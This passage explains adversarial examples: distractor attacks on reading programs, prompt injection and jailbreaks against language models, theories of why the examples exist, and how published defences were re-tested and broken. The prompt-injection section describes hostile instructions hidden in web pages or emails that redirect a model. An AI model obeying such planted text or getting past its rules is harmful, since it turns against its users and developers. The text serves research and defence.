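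Jia and Liang saw this as the opposite of the weakness in image networks, which react to changes that should make no difference. The reading programs missed a difference that should matter, treating a sentence about another player in another game as if it answered the question. Those programs predate today's language models, so their scores are out of date, but attackers still exploit models' failure to tell relevant text from text that merely looks relevant.

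### Prompt injection

Many language models read web pages, emails and files on a user's behalf. They receive this material and the user's instructions in one stream of text. In a prompt injection, the attacker writes instructions into the outside material, hoping the model will follow them as if they came from the user. For example, a web page that a model is asked to summarise might contain a line telling it to recommend a certain product. The attack is more serious when the model can also send messages or run programs.

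In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get past the developer's rules, whereas in a prompt injection the user is usually the victim. Either attack can use ordinary sentences written by a person, strings optimised by a program, or perturbed images, although images that jailbreak one model have transferred poorly to others.

The right answer is harder to establish for prompt injection than for a photograph. If a user says "do what this email asks", a competent assistant should follow the email's instructions, within reason. Whether the same sentence is an attack depends on who wrote it and what the user has authorised, and neither can be determined from the wording alone. A test of prompt injection therefore has to specify what the user wants before anyone can count errors.

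### Which cases meet the narrow definition

All these attacks can produce adversarial examples in the broad sense. For physical objects and text, whether the examples also meet the narrow definition often depends on which changes count toward the budget.

| Case | Narrow sense? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed speech | Yes | The loudness of the change has a limit, and listeners still hear the original words |
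| Perturbed images given to language models | Yes | Nie and colleagues used an L-infinity budget of 16 brightness steps |
| Printed turtle | Nearly | The search penalised visible change but set no fixed limit |
| Stickers and glasses | Only if the budget counts altered area | The colours inside that area can change completely |
| Toaster patch | No | The patch is meant to be conspicuous and can cover much of the scene |
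| Padded malware | Only if the budget counts edits | The file remains malicious, but it may grow a lot |
| Distractor sentence | Only if one added sentence counts as small | The answer to the question stays the same |
| Optimised string added to a refused request | Only if the budget counts added words | The model should still refuse |
| Prompt injection | Usually not | Attackers can write as much as they like, and often no ordinary original exists |

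CharBot, an attack in Li's survey, also falls outside the narrow sense, in this case because its small edits change the right answer while the detector's answer stays the same. Some malware contacts its operators through program-generated internet addresses, which detectors try to recognise by their spelling. CharBot changes two characters at random in the address of a legitimate site, turning a harmless address into a malicious one. The most effective detector tested caught only about 55% of these addresses when set to raise false alarms on 0.1% of legitimate names. The digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered to change their meaning likewise fooled classifiers, whose answers stayed the same.

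## Why adversarial examples exist

Attackers can find adversarial examples for almost any neural network, but researchers still disagree about why they are so common. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, note that no explanation is widely accepted, and Thériault (2026), in *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics*, still calls the theory unclear. Any explanation has to account for why nearly every image has a small perturbation that causes an error, why random noise of the same size rarely does, and why many perturbations also fool networks that weren't used to create them.

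Researchers have looked for the cause of adversarial examples in how networks add up small changes, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, the training data, and how networks store what they learn.

### Many small changes

In a linear model, tiny changes to thousands of inputs can add up to a large change in the score. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave almost linearly and so have the same weakness. The best evidence for this is that the fast gradient sign method, which relies on that assumption, often causes an error in a single step.

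The theorem that Daniely and Mehalel proved in 2026 makes this reasoning rigorous for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. Their network has random weights and answers one of two classes, depending on whether its score is positive or negative. They show that three things are true with high probability:

- the score of a given image is no further from zero than some constant a;
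- the gradient of the score at that image has a length of at least C;
- the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C from the image.

The gradient's length therefore stays above 2C/3 throughout that region. If the score is positive, following the gradient downhill for a distance of 2a/C lowers it by at least 2a/C × 2C/3 = 4a/3, which is more than enough to make it negative. This distance does not grow with the size of the image, but the image's L2 norm does. For a colour image with 150,528 values, most of them well above zero, the perturbation's norm is about 1/388 of the image's, times a constant that depends on the network's design.

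The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, layers that do not widen much from one to the next, and a smooth nonlinear function between them. The smoothness requirement excludes ReLU, a common function with a kink at zero, although Daniely and Mehalel expect a similar result for it. Because the weights are random, the weakness can arise without any misleading pattern in a training set. But the theorem concerns changes in the network's answer, which are not necessarily errors.

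This difference is a problem for the linear explanation in general. The four-pixel classifier can have lopsided weights (4, 1, −1, −4) or weights of equal size (2.5, 2.5, −2.5, −2.5). Both versions are exactly linear, and an attacker who changes every pixel by ε can lower either score by 10ε. The lopsided version makes mistakes under attack, but the equal-weight version changes its answer only when the bottom row has actually become brighter. Linearity therefore explains why the score is easy to move, but not why training produces weights that let it move when the right answer hasn't changed.

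Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, also object that some adversarial examples lie where the linear approximation no longer holds, and that less linear classifiers have not been more robust.

### Distances in many dimensions

Geometry alone might put errors close to almost every input. Suppose a classifier for points on the surface of a ball with a radius of 1 errs only inside a cap around the north pole that covers 0.1% of the surface. In three dimensions, a point on the equator is 1.37 away from the cap. In 1,000 dimensions, it is only about 0.1 away, because nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator, an effect called concentration of measure. Half of all points are then within about 0.1 of an error, although only one point in a thousand is misclassified. An error region of any other shape with the same area would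 have at least as many points close to it.

*Adversarial Spheres* (2018), by Gilmer, Metz and others, applied such geometry to data lying on two concentric spheres. Later theorems covered many more kinds of data, but some of them still needed a classifier that makes a few mistakes on ordinary inputs. Shafahi and others dropped that condition in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2019). They treat an image with n values between 0 and 1 as a point in an n-dimensional cube. For each class, U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube, where a density of 1 means an even spread over the whole cube. Take a class to which the classifier assigns less than half of the cube, and pick a random member of it. The probability that the classifier already gets this member wrong, or that a perturbation with an L2 norm of at most ε changes its label, is at least

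1 − U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

If ten classes each filled a tenth of the cube evenly, U would be 10, and the formula would give 93% at ε = 1. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 1, spread evenly over 150,528 colour values, changes each value by less than one brightness step.

The example also shows a weakness in the argument. If the ten classes fill the cube and the classifier is perfect, its answer changes only where the right answer changes, so none of these perturbations causes an error. Photographs do not behave like this, because people do not see a different object when each value moves by less than a brightness step. Trusov, Limonova and Arlazarov (2025) argue in *A decade of adversarial examples* that since the perturbations do not affect people, some function must exist that classifies images correctly and is not affected either, but training fails to find it. Ilyas and colleagues add that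 researchers have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard image collections, which a strict geometric barrier would not allow.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, checked whether real image classes are as spread out as Shafahi's theorem requires. They put a box around all the images in a class and measured how fast the box's volume shrinks as the number of values per image, n, grows. They write the volume as e^(−λn), so a larger λ means a more tightly packed class. Across their three image collections, the average λ was between 0.80 and 1.28 at 32 × 32 pixels, and between 2.27 and 2.91 at 96 × 96. Such small volumes make U so large that the formula gives a probability below zero, which is uninformative.

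Their measurement is rough because it relies on altered copies of pictures, which understate the real variety. A box requires more pictures than there are values in each picture, so they made at least 30,000 per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and otherwise altering a few hundred or a few thousand originals. But at the perturbation sizes in their experiments, the formula is informative only if λ is at most about 0.0003, and poor sampling is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the measured λ and that limit.

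Experiments still showed the effect that the theorem was meant to explain. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on pictures of vegetable seeds, pictures of food, and AI-generated pictures, which the networks had to sort by the program that made them. They shrank the same pictures to four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, and used four network designs, each with no defence or one of three defences. For each network, they measured the mean squared change per value needed to fool it on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. From the smallest size to the largest, this figure for the most robust network fell by a factor of about 6 for food, 15 for seeds and more than 20 for the generated pictures.

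The change per value is smaller in larger pictures, but the total L2 norm of the perturbation rose by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 2.7 because the largest pictures have 39 times as many values as the smallest. Change per value is the fairer measure here, because enlarging a picture together with its perturbation increases the norm without making the change easier to see.

The same trend appeared with CLIP, although its image encoder stayed frozen and received every picture resized to 224 × 224 pixels. On undefended food classifiers built on CLIP, the change per value required for an attack fell by a factor of 6.5. This suggests that finer control over the picture helps the attacker even when the network's input size stays the same.

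The group also extended Shafahi's theorem to targeted attacks. Under similar assumptions, the extra change needed to produce a specific wrong label, rather than any wrong label, becomes negligible as the number of dimensions grows. In their experiments, targeted attacks required on average two to four times the squared change of untargeted ones, and the ratio usually fell as pictures got larger. The group leaves open whether high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real images or the design of neural networks is responsible. One clue is that resolution had the strongest effect on the generated pictures, for which the group thinks classifiers have to rely on weaker cues.

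### Features that predict well but are fragile

Ilyas and colleagues look for the cause in cues of this kind. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, such as how furry the image looks or how strong a faint texture is. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and features rescaled to average zero, a feature f is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[ y × f(x) ] > 0

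where E is the average over ordinary images. It is robust if it still agrees after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation δ within the budget:

E[ min over δ of y × f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful for classification, but an attacker can use a small perturbation to make it point to the wrong class.

Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not discourage a model from using such features. In an invented task with two independent measurements, measurement A averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Measurement B averages only +0.1 and −0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.05. If both follow a bell curve, a classifier using A alone is right 84% of the time, one using B alone 98%, and one using both 99%. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its average in the positive class divided by the square of its standard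 deviation, which gives 1 for A and 40 for B. A typical member of the positive class, with A = 1 and B = 0.1, scores 1 + 4 = 5. Lowering B by 0.2 changes the score to 1 − 4 = −3 and flips the answer, even though A, the only measurement that differs enough between the classes for a person to notice, has not changed.

Ilyas and colleagues analyse the general version of this case, with two bell-shaped clouds of data. Here lopsided weights are more accurate than even weights, which explains why training would prefer them. The linear explanation lacks such a reason, and in the four-pixel task lopsided weights were no more accurate than even ones.

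### The relabelling experiment

The group tested whether real images contain such features by training a network on pictures whose labels all look wrong to people. The steps for CIFAR-10 were as follows.

1. Train an ordinary network on the ordinary photographs.
2. Give each training photograph a new label. In one version of the experiment this is a random class. In the other it is always the next class on the list, so every dog becomes a "frog" and every frog a "horse".
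3. Use projected gradient descent to perturb the photograph until the network gives it the new label. The L2 budget is 0.5, or about two brightness steps per colour value.
4. Save the perturbed photograph with its new label. To a person it is a normal picture of a dog, labelled "frog".
5. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures alone.
6. Test the new network on ordinary, unperturbed photographs with their correct labels.

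The group did the same with Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet that has nine broad classes such as dog, bird and fish. These are the new networks' accuracies on ordinary photographs:

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed photographs, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed photographs, next class's label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

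Random guessing would score about 10%. The bottom row is the most striking because everything a person can see in those pictures points to the wrong class. A network that learned only from visible shapes would call a new dog a frog and score close to zero. The new network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned from the perturbations, and the patterns it learned must also appear in unperturbed images of dogs and frogs.

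The group then did the reverse and built training pictures without the fragile features. They took a network trained to resist attacks and, for each photograph, adjusted an unrelated picture until the network's last internal layer responded to both in the same way. A new network trained on these pictures had a clean accuracy of 85.4% and a robust accuracy of 48.2% at an L2 budget of 0.25. A network trained on the original photographs had a robust accuracy of 4.5%, and one trained on pictures built with a non-robust network had 0.8%. All three networks had an ordinary design and training procedure, so the difference came from the training pictures.

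### The published replies

The online journal Distill published six comments on the paper, along with the group's replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that the commenters Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were sceptical at first but independently reproduced the relabelling experiment.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh identified a flaw in the version with random labels. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random relabelling removes its correlation with the labels. An attack that pushes each picture towards its new label may then shift the feature by 0.1 in that direction, too little to reverse its sign but enough for a new network to learn from. Goh showed that this leakage accounts for a small part of the result with random labels. He found no evidence of it with the fixed labels,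 where a robust feature still strongly indicates the wrong class after a shift of 0.1.

Eric Wallace showed that a network can also learn from another network's mistakes on unperturbed images, or from its labels for pictures of unrelated things, so the relabelling result might be a case of one network copying another. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that this copying is what they had proposed, since the copied features must be useful on real images for the new network to do well on them. Wallace's networks could learn from visible things, such as a green background that a network associates with frogs, but with the fixed labels the visible content misleads the new network, so his experiments do not offer another explanation for that result.

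The most important reply was from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He built adversarial examples that contain no useful features. His attack pushes an image towards a wrong label on one network while keeping the correct label on ten others, which have the same design but different random starting weights. In symbols, it minimises

L(f, x, target) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, correct label)

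where f is the network under attack and the fᵢ are the other ten. He compared this attack with standard projected gradient descent on CIFAR-10, and then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed labels.

| Attack | Fools the original network | Gets the same wrong label from a newly trained network | Accuracy on ordinary photographs after training on the relabelled pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
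| Standard, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Standard, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

Within the same budgets, a network also has errors that are specific to it and from which another network learns nothing about real images. Nakkiran calls these bugs. His figures also qualify the original result by showing that how much a network learns from fragile features depends on the attack. After training on the standard L-infinity attacks, the new network followed the visible content more often than the perturbation, giving an ordinary photograph the next class's label 40.4% of the time and the correct label 23.7% of the time.

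Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when its data contain no fragile features. In his task, images are entirely black or entirely white apart from slight noise, and 10% of the training labels are wrong. Pixel values run from −1 for black to +1 for white, and a simple linear classifier resists any L-infinity perturbation up to 0.9. He trained a deep network on 10,000 of these images until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 could then change its answer on almost every test image. The network was robust after a single pass through the data, so the fragility came from fitting the wrong labels.

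Engstrom and colleagues accept these results and say they never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. They claim that removing a network's bugs will not eliminate adversarial examples as long as the network also relies on fragile features. The experiments on both sides support this weaker claim. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reproduces the relabelling experiment and keeps the distinction between bugs and features, using the term "adversarial bugs" only for attacks that do not directly use non-robust features.

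Nakkiran considers the formal definition of a non-robust feature empty, because every dataset has non-robust features under it. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows, for example, that mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one gives a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. But an attack on the mixture would reverse only the useless part, so a network trained on the relabelled pictures would fail on ordinary photographs. The relabelling experiment is therefore better evidence for useful non-robust features than the definition it was meant to illustrate.

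### Why attacks transfer

If fragile features are properties of the data, networks trained separately on similar data should learn many of the same ones. A perturbation that reverses such a feature will then mislead every network that relies on it.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this idea with five network designs. They trained each on relabelled pictures made with a ResNet-50, using the fixed labels, and measured its accuracy on ordinary photographs. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also the ones that, after normal training, were fooled most often by attacks made using the ResNet-50. Five designs is a small sample, and some other similarity to ResNet-50 could produce the same pattern. Nakkiran's results are stronger evidence, because he changed the attack and kept the network design the same. Once he had removed whatever the networks had in common, the perturbations stopped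 transferring, and new networks no longer learned anything useful from them.

Shared features would also explain why the five ImageNet networks that Liu and colleagues mapped had nearly the same boundary around the region given the correct label. The gap in how often a chosen wrong label transferred is harder to explain: at most 4% of the time in their tests, but 82.5% in Nakkiran's L2 runs. Nakkiran's networks had the same design and only ten labels, while those of Liu and colleagues differed in design and had a thousand. The networks may share the features that identify the correct class more closely than those that distinguish one wrong class from hundreds of others, but neither experiment tested this.

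The other explanations need an extra assumption to account for transfer. Two nearly linear networks are vulnerable to the same perturbation only if their gradients point in similar directions. The geometric theorems show that each network has some small adversarial perturbation, but not that different networks share one.

### Features that interfere with each other

Gorton and Lewis trace adversarial examples to the way a network stores features. A layer with n units can keep n features separate by giving each its own direction, at right angles to all the others. Networks seem to store many more than n features. They can do this because most features are absent from most images, so features whose directions overlap are rarely active at the same time. Researchers call this superposition. Activating one feature also slightly activates every feature that overlaps with it, but networks learn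 thresholds that suppress this interference when it is weak.

An attacker can make the interference strong by weakly activating many features at once. Suppose many features each overlap with the feature "dog" by 0.1, and the network ignores any "dog" signal below 0.3. An ordinary picture of a car might fully activate two of them, which produces a signal of 0.2 and has no effect. An attacker who activates 80 of them by just 0.05 each produces a signal of 80 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.4, and the network detects a dog. The attacker can repeat this in each layer, so the errors build up. The perturbation looks like noise because it consists of traces of many features that have nothing to do with dogs.

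The idea comes from Elhage and others (2022), and Gorton and Lewis tested it on small artificial networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Researchers can measure superposition exactly in these networks and control it by changing how often each feature is active, because networks store more features when each is active less often. Across 30 networks, vulnerability rose with the amount of superposition, except for one dip where the networks stored features as pairs of opposites. The correlation was about 0.99 with the attack that Elhage's group had designed. Training the networks on attacks also reduced their superposition.

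The evidence from real networks is less direct because no method exists for changing the amount of superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis could only estimate it, using sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features. These should be less accurate when there is more superposition. On ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, the autoencoders were more accurate for networks trained to resist stronger attacks. Projected gradient descent also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351.

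Gorton and Lewis could not think of another reason why robust networks would be easier to rebuild, but the work of Ilyas and colleagues suggests one. If training on attacks makes a network drop its fragile features, the network has fewer features to store, and superposition falls as a side effect. The jump from 126 to 351 is hard to interpret, because the fast gradient sign method raised the count only to 128, even though its single step is often enough to cause an error. Gorton and Lewis conclude that superposition is probably a major factor but may not be the only one. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) proposes the same mechanism, using toy models and public datasets.

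### What would tell the explanations apart

These explanations partly answer different questions, so several can be true of the same attack. A perturbation might reverse a fragile pattern in the data by adding up thousands of small changes, which are easier to hide in a larger image. Interference might be why the network responds so strongly to that pattern. Gorton and Lewis think the relabelling result occurs because attacks contain interfering combinations of features that are useful in themselves, so a new network can learn from them.

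Existing results show that some proposed causes of adversarial examples cannot be the only cause. Fragile features cannot be, because adversarial examples also exist for Daniely and Mehalel's untrained networks, which have not learned any such features, and for Nakkiran's black and white images, which do not contain any. The number of inputs and the near-linear design of networks cannot fully explain adversarial examples either, because Ilyas and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 4.5% to 48.2% by changing only the training images. Thériault reaches a similar conclusion for dense Hopfield networks, a simple kind of memory network, whose robustness depends on how they have fitted their data.

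Three further experiments would help to separate the explanations.

- Enlarge pictures by copying each pixel into a block, which adds inputs without adding detail. If the number of inputs matters in itself, attacks should become fainter, as they did for Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues. If fragile features in the fine detail are responsible, little should change. Shafahi and others tried this with handwritten digits, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the digits too simple for a firm conclusion.
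- Count the active features during Nakkiran's attack. If each network packs its features together in its own way, interference could be the source of the errors that don't transfer, and the count should rise at least as much as it does under an ordinary attack.
- Reduce superposition in a real network without changing which features it has learned. Robustness should improve if interference is a cause, and stay the same if superposition only falls as a side effect of dropping fragile features.

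Better training could in principle remove bugs like those in Nakkiran's black and white task without reducing accuracy, since the robust solution there is also the most accurate one. But a network that ignores fragile features loses information that helps it on ordinary images. Superposition is also useful to a network, and Gorton and Lewis expect that reducing it would reduce the network's capacity.

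## How defences are tested and why most have failed

Researchers have no agreed explanation of adversarial examples, so they usually cannot work out from theory how strong a defence is and instead attack the defended model and count its errors. The resulting robust accuracy is only an upper bound, because an attack tries only a few of the perturbations within the budget. A lower bound requires a proof. If the best attack fools a model on 60 of 100 images, its true robust accuracy on those images is at most 40% and could be zero.

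Using several attacks tightens the bound on robust accuracy, provided the tester combines them image by image. Suppose two attacks each succeed on half the images, but on different halves. Reporting either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) recommends counting an image as lost if any attack succeeds on it, which in this case gives 0%.

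They also insist on adaptive attacks. An attack is adaptive if its designer starts from a complete description of the defence and uses everything about it that the threat model allows an attacker to know. The defender has to show that no attack works, because an attacker needs only one that does. If the defender changes the defence, the old result no longer applies and the attackers have to start again, as they did when developers retrained Go programs against the exploit.

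### Detectors

Some defences leave the classifier unchanged and try to detect and reject altered inputs. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers. They considered an attacker who does not know that a detector exists, one who knows its type but not its parameters, and one who knows everything.

Six of the ten defences did much worse than expected even against the attacker who knew nothing about them. One, which examines the network's inner layers, caught 99% of simple attacks. It caught 81% of attacks made with Carlini and Wagner's own method, while also rejecting 28% of ordinary images.

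Another detector is a digit network retrained with an eleventh label for altered images. It caught 98.5% of attacks by attackers who didn't know about it. An attacker who knows about the extra label runs the usual search on the retrained network and treats that label as one more answer to avoid. This worked every time, and the average L2 norm of the perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

A third detector relied on a statistical difference that was an artefact of the MNIST dataset. MNIST digits are centred, so the border pixels of ordinary images are nearly always zero, while attacks tend to brighten them slightly. An attacker can evade the detector by leaving the border unchanged, and the difference does not exist in the colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

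The most successful detector runs an image through the network about 30 times, switching off different random units each time, and rejects the image if the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on it failed because the loss was badly scaled, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. Their second attack averaged the loss over many versions of the network with random units switched off, and it succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations had to be about five times as large as without the detector, but people still could not see them. A failed adaptive attack therefore doesn't prove that a defence is robust, since this detector would have looked fairly strong against an informed attacker if Carlini and Wagner had stopped after their first attempt.

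### How rounding hides an error

Defensive distillation stopped attacks by accident, because the computer rounded the gradients to zero. The same thing happens to the four-pixel classifier if it first rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 0.2. The picture (0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4) is unchanged and still scores 1.0. Changing any pixel by 0.01 doesn't alter the rounded picture, so all four slopes are zero and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow.

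A small change to the picture can still cause an error. If the top left pixel falls to 0.49 and the bottom right pixel rises to 0.51, the rounded picture is (0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6), which scores −0.6, so the classifier answers "bottom". This is wrong, because the top row of the altered picture is clearly brighter, with a total of 1.09 against 0.91. Without rounding, the classifier gives the same picture a score of 0.12 and gets it right. The rounding has hidden the slopes and also created an error that the undefended classifier does not make.

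To get around this, the attacker runs the real classifier, including the rounding, but computes the slopes as if the rounding step returned its input unchanged. The slopes of the score are then 4, 1, −1 and −4, which show the attacker which two pixels to change. Athalye and colleagues used this method to defeat a published defence that reduces the number of brightness levels in an image. It also works on other components that block gradients, if the attacker can find a smooth function that behaves similarly.

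Randomness can also mask gradients, because a gradient computed from one random draw may be wrong for the next. Attackers can average the gradients over many draws, as in the search that produced the 3D-printed turtle. Long chains of repeated computation can make gradients vanish or explode, and an attacker can sometimes avoid this by searching over a different set of variables.

### The re-test of 2018

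Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences at one leading conference, ICLR 2018, that claimed white-box robustness without offering a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The group broke six of these completely and one partly. These are some of the accuracies before and after, at the budgets the group tested:

| Defence | Images | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy in the re-test |
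|---|---|---|---|
| Encode each pixel as a row of on-off values | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| The same, plus training on attacks | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Resize and pad the image at random | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Rebuild the image from patches of clean ones, and similar transformations | ImageNet | Over 60% for the best | 0% |
| "Purify" the image with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

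In the second row, adding the encoding made the network less robust, since training on attacks alone gives nearly 50% at the same budget. The designers had trained the network on a weak attack, which did not make it robust to a stronger one. The two defences whose claims held up both trained the network on attacks, and neither masked gradients.

Athalye and colleagues list several signs that a test has gone wrong:

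- a single-step attack beats an iterative one;
- an attacker without the weights beats one who has them;
- random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack misses;
- a much larger budget barely helps the attacker;
- an attacker who may change every pixel to anything still does not reduce accuracy to zero.

The last sign appears in *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on networks that read ballots. One network still had an accuracy of 16% under an iterative attack with an unlimited budget, which the study attributes to gradient masking with the usual loss function. However, these signs show only that an attack is performing badly, and masking is one possible reason. In Rajhans and Khawarev's test of a phishing detector, a single-step attack beat projected gradient descent because they had set the step size for projected gradient descent too small.

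### Defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

By 2020 nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one using existing techniques. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without considering how to adapt it to the new one.

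One defence deliberately destroyed gradients by keeping only the largest values in each layer and setting the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image could then switch which values survived and make the loss jump. The defence's designers had tested it with attacks transferred from a separately trained copy, which they considered the strongest black-box method. Tramèr and colleagues reply that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can't refute a claimed accuracy below about 50%. They instead averaged the loss's slope at 20,000 random points around the image and used the result to guide their attack. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a claimed 13.1% to 0%, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for a version trained on adversarial examples.

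Another defence added random noise to each input and rejected it if the network's scores changed in an unusual way. This test easily spots standard attacks. Projected gradient descent produces images on which the network is abnormally confident, while the Carlini and Wagner attack stops just past the decision boundary, where a little noise changes the network's answer. Tramèr's group instead took an ordinary image from another class and perturbed the input until its scores matched that image's. With a single source of noise, the detector caught 17% of these inputs, compared with a claimed rate of 71.4%. The detector caught none when the attack also averaged over the noise.

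A classifier built from three networks failed because its random component varied so much that it misclassified an unaltered test image 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could resubmit the same image until the classifier made a mistake.

Tramèr's group picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not show that every published defence fails. They also say some of the techniques may still have merit. In all but one case, the defence's designers accepted that the attack worked.

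Some newer defences still rely on traces that standard attacks leave. In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) try to recover an altered image's original label by attacking the image again until its label changes. This works best when the first attack stopped just past the model's decision boundary, and they acknowledge that images farther from the boundary are harder to correct. An attacker who knew about the method could try to produce such images by making the model more confident in the wrong label, which is a standard option in the Carlini and Wagner attack.

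### AutoAttack

Designing an attack for each defence takes skill, and the defence's own designers may not try very hard to break it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, offered a standard minimum test, AutoAttack, that needs no tuning. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD with the ordinary loss;
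- Auto-PGD with a loss based on ratios of score differences, which does not change if a model makes all its scores a hundred times larger;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer;
- Square Attack, which uses only the model's scores and no gradients.

The model fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds. Using several attacks helps because some fail badly on particular models, and because attacks with similar success rates often succeed on different images. Croce and Hein ran the test on more than 50 published models and got a lower robust accuracy than reported in all but one case. Melis, Scionis and colleagues write in *Less is more?* that researchers have not sufficiently explored how much each attack contributes.

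AutoAttack is not adaptive, because it runs the same procedure against every defence. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) shows how misleading its results can be. The paper adds a small extra network in front of a classifier and picks one of several such models at random for each answer. The extra network masks the gradients, and the random choice disrupts attacks that use only scores. With ordinary classifiers, this combination came close to the best published results under AutoAttack but had almost no accuracy under adaptive attacks. With classifiers that had been trained on attacks, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.8% under AutoAttack and 18.2% under an adaptive attack with the same budget. Random choice alone does not explain the gap, since AutoAttack worked well against other randomised groups of models in the same paper.

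### One defence and its re-test

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) introduced a defence that appeared to match or beat the best existing ones on a public leaderboard without any training on attacks. The defence was inspired by the small, constant movements of the human eye.

1. Make four versions of the image, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. Add noise to each, shift it by up to three pixels and slightly alter its contrast and colour.
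2. Stack the four versions and have one network classify them together.
3. Train a simple linear classifier on each of the network's inner layers. An attack on the final answer mostly leaves the earlier layers' answers intact.
4. Combine the layers' scores in a way that no single layer can dominate.

For the last step, Fort and Lakshminarayanan subtract each layer's highest score from all its scores. They then subtract each class's highest remaining score across the layers from all of that class's scores, and take the third-highest result for each class. When they combine equally good models instead of layers, they take the median. Suppose two models score "dog" 5 and "cat" 0, while an attacker has pushed a third to "dog" 0 and "cat" 30. An average would give "cat" 10 and "dog" 3.3. After the subtractions, the median is 0 for "dog" and −5 for "cat", so the answer is "dog".

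Under AutoAttack's setting for randomised models, with a budget of 8 brightness steps, the strongest version had a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Adding some training on attacks raised these figures to 78% and 51%, 5 and 9 points above the best earlier results. The CIFAR-10 figures came from only 128 images, so chance could shift them by about 8 points either way.

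Fort and Lakshminarayanan had two other reasons for confidence. Attacks on their models produced changes that people could recognise as features of the target class, and a check suggested that the combining step was very unlikely to be masking gradients.

*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2024) found that both the randomness in Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence and the way it combines predictions mask gradients severely. The combining step probably does this because it takes a median or third-highest score, which depends on only one layer at a time. A different layer can supply that score when the image changes, so a gradient that is right at one point soon becomes useless. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this switching to hinder attackers.

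The first version of the re-test reported that accuracy fell almost to zero, but its code contained an error. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured its budget from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. The total change could therefore reach 160 brightness steps instead of 8. Fort found the error by tracking the size of the perturbation, which had reached about 31 steps after four rounds (*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, 2025). Zhang and the senior researcher, Florian Tramèr, acknowledged the mistake.

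With the error corrected, accuracy fell from 61.8% to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.9% to 13.6% on CIFAR-100. Zhang's group had attacked the demonstration code that Fort released, not the larger model behind the 72% claim. Fort ran his own adaptive attack on a stronger model and reported a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. The defence therefore provides some robustness. But a model of this kind had scored about 46% against AutoAttack, so even Fort's figure appears to be far below the original claim.

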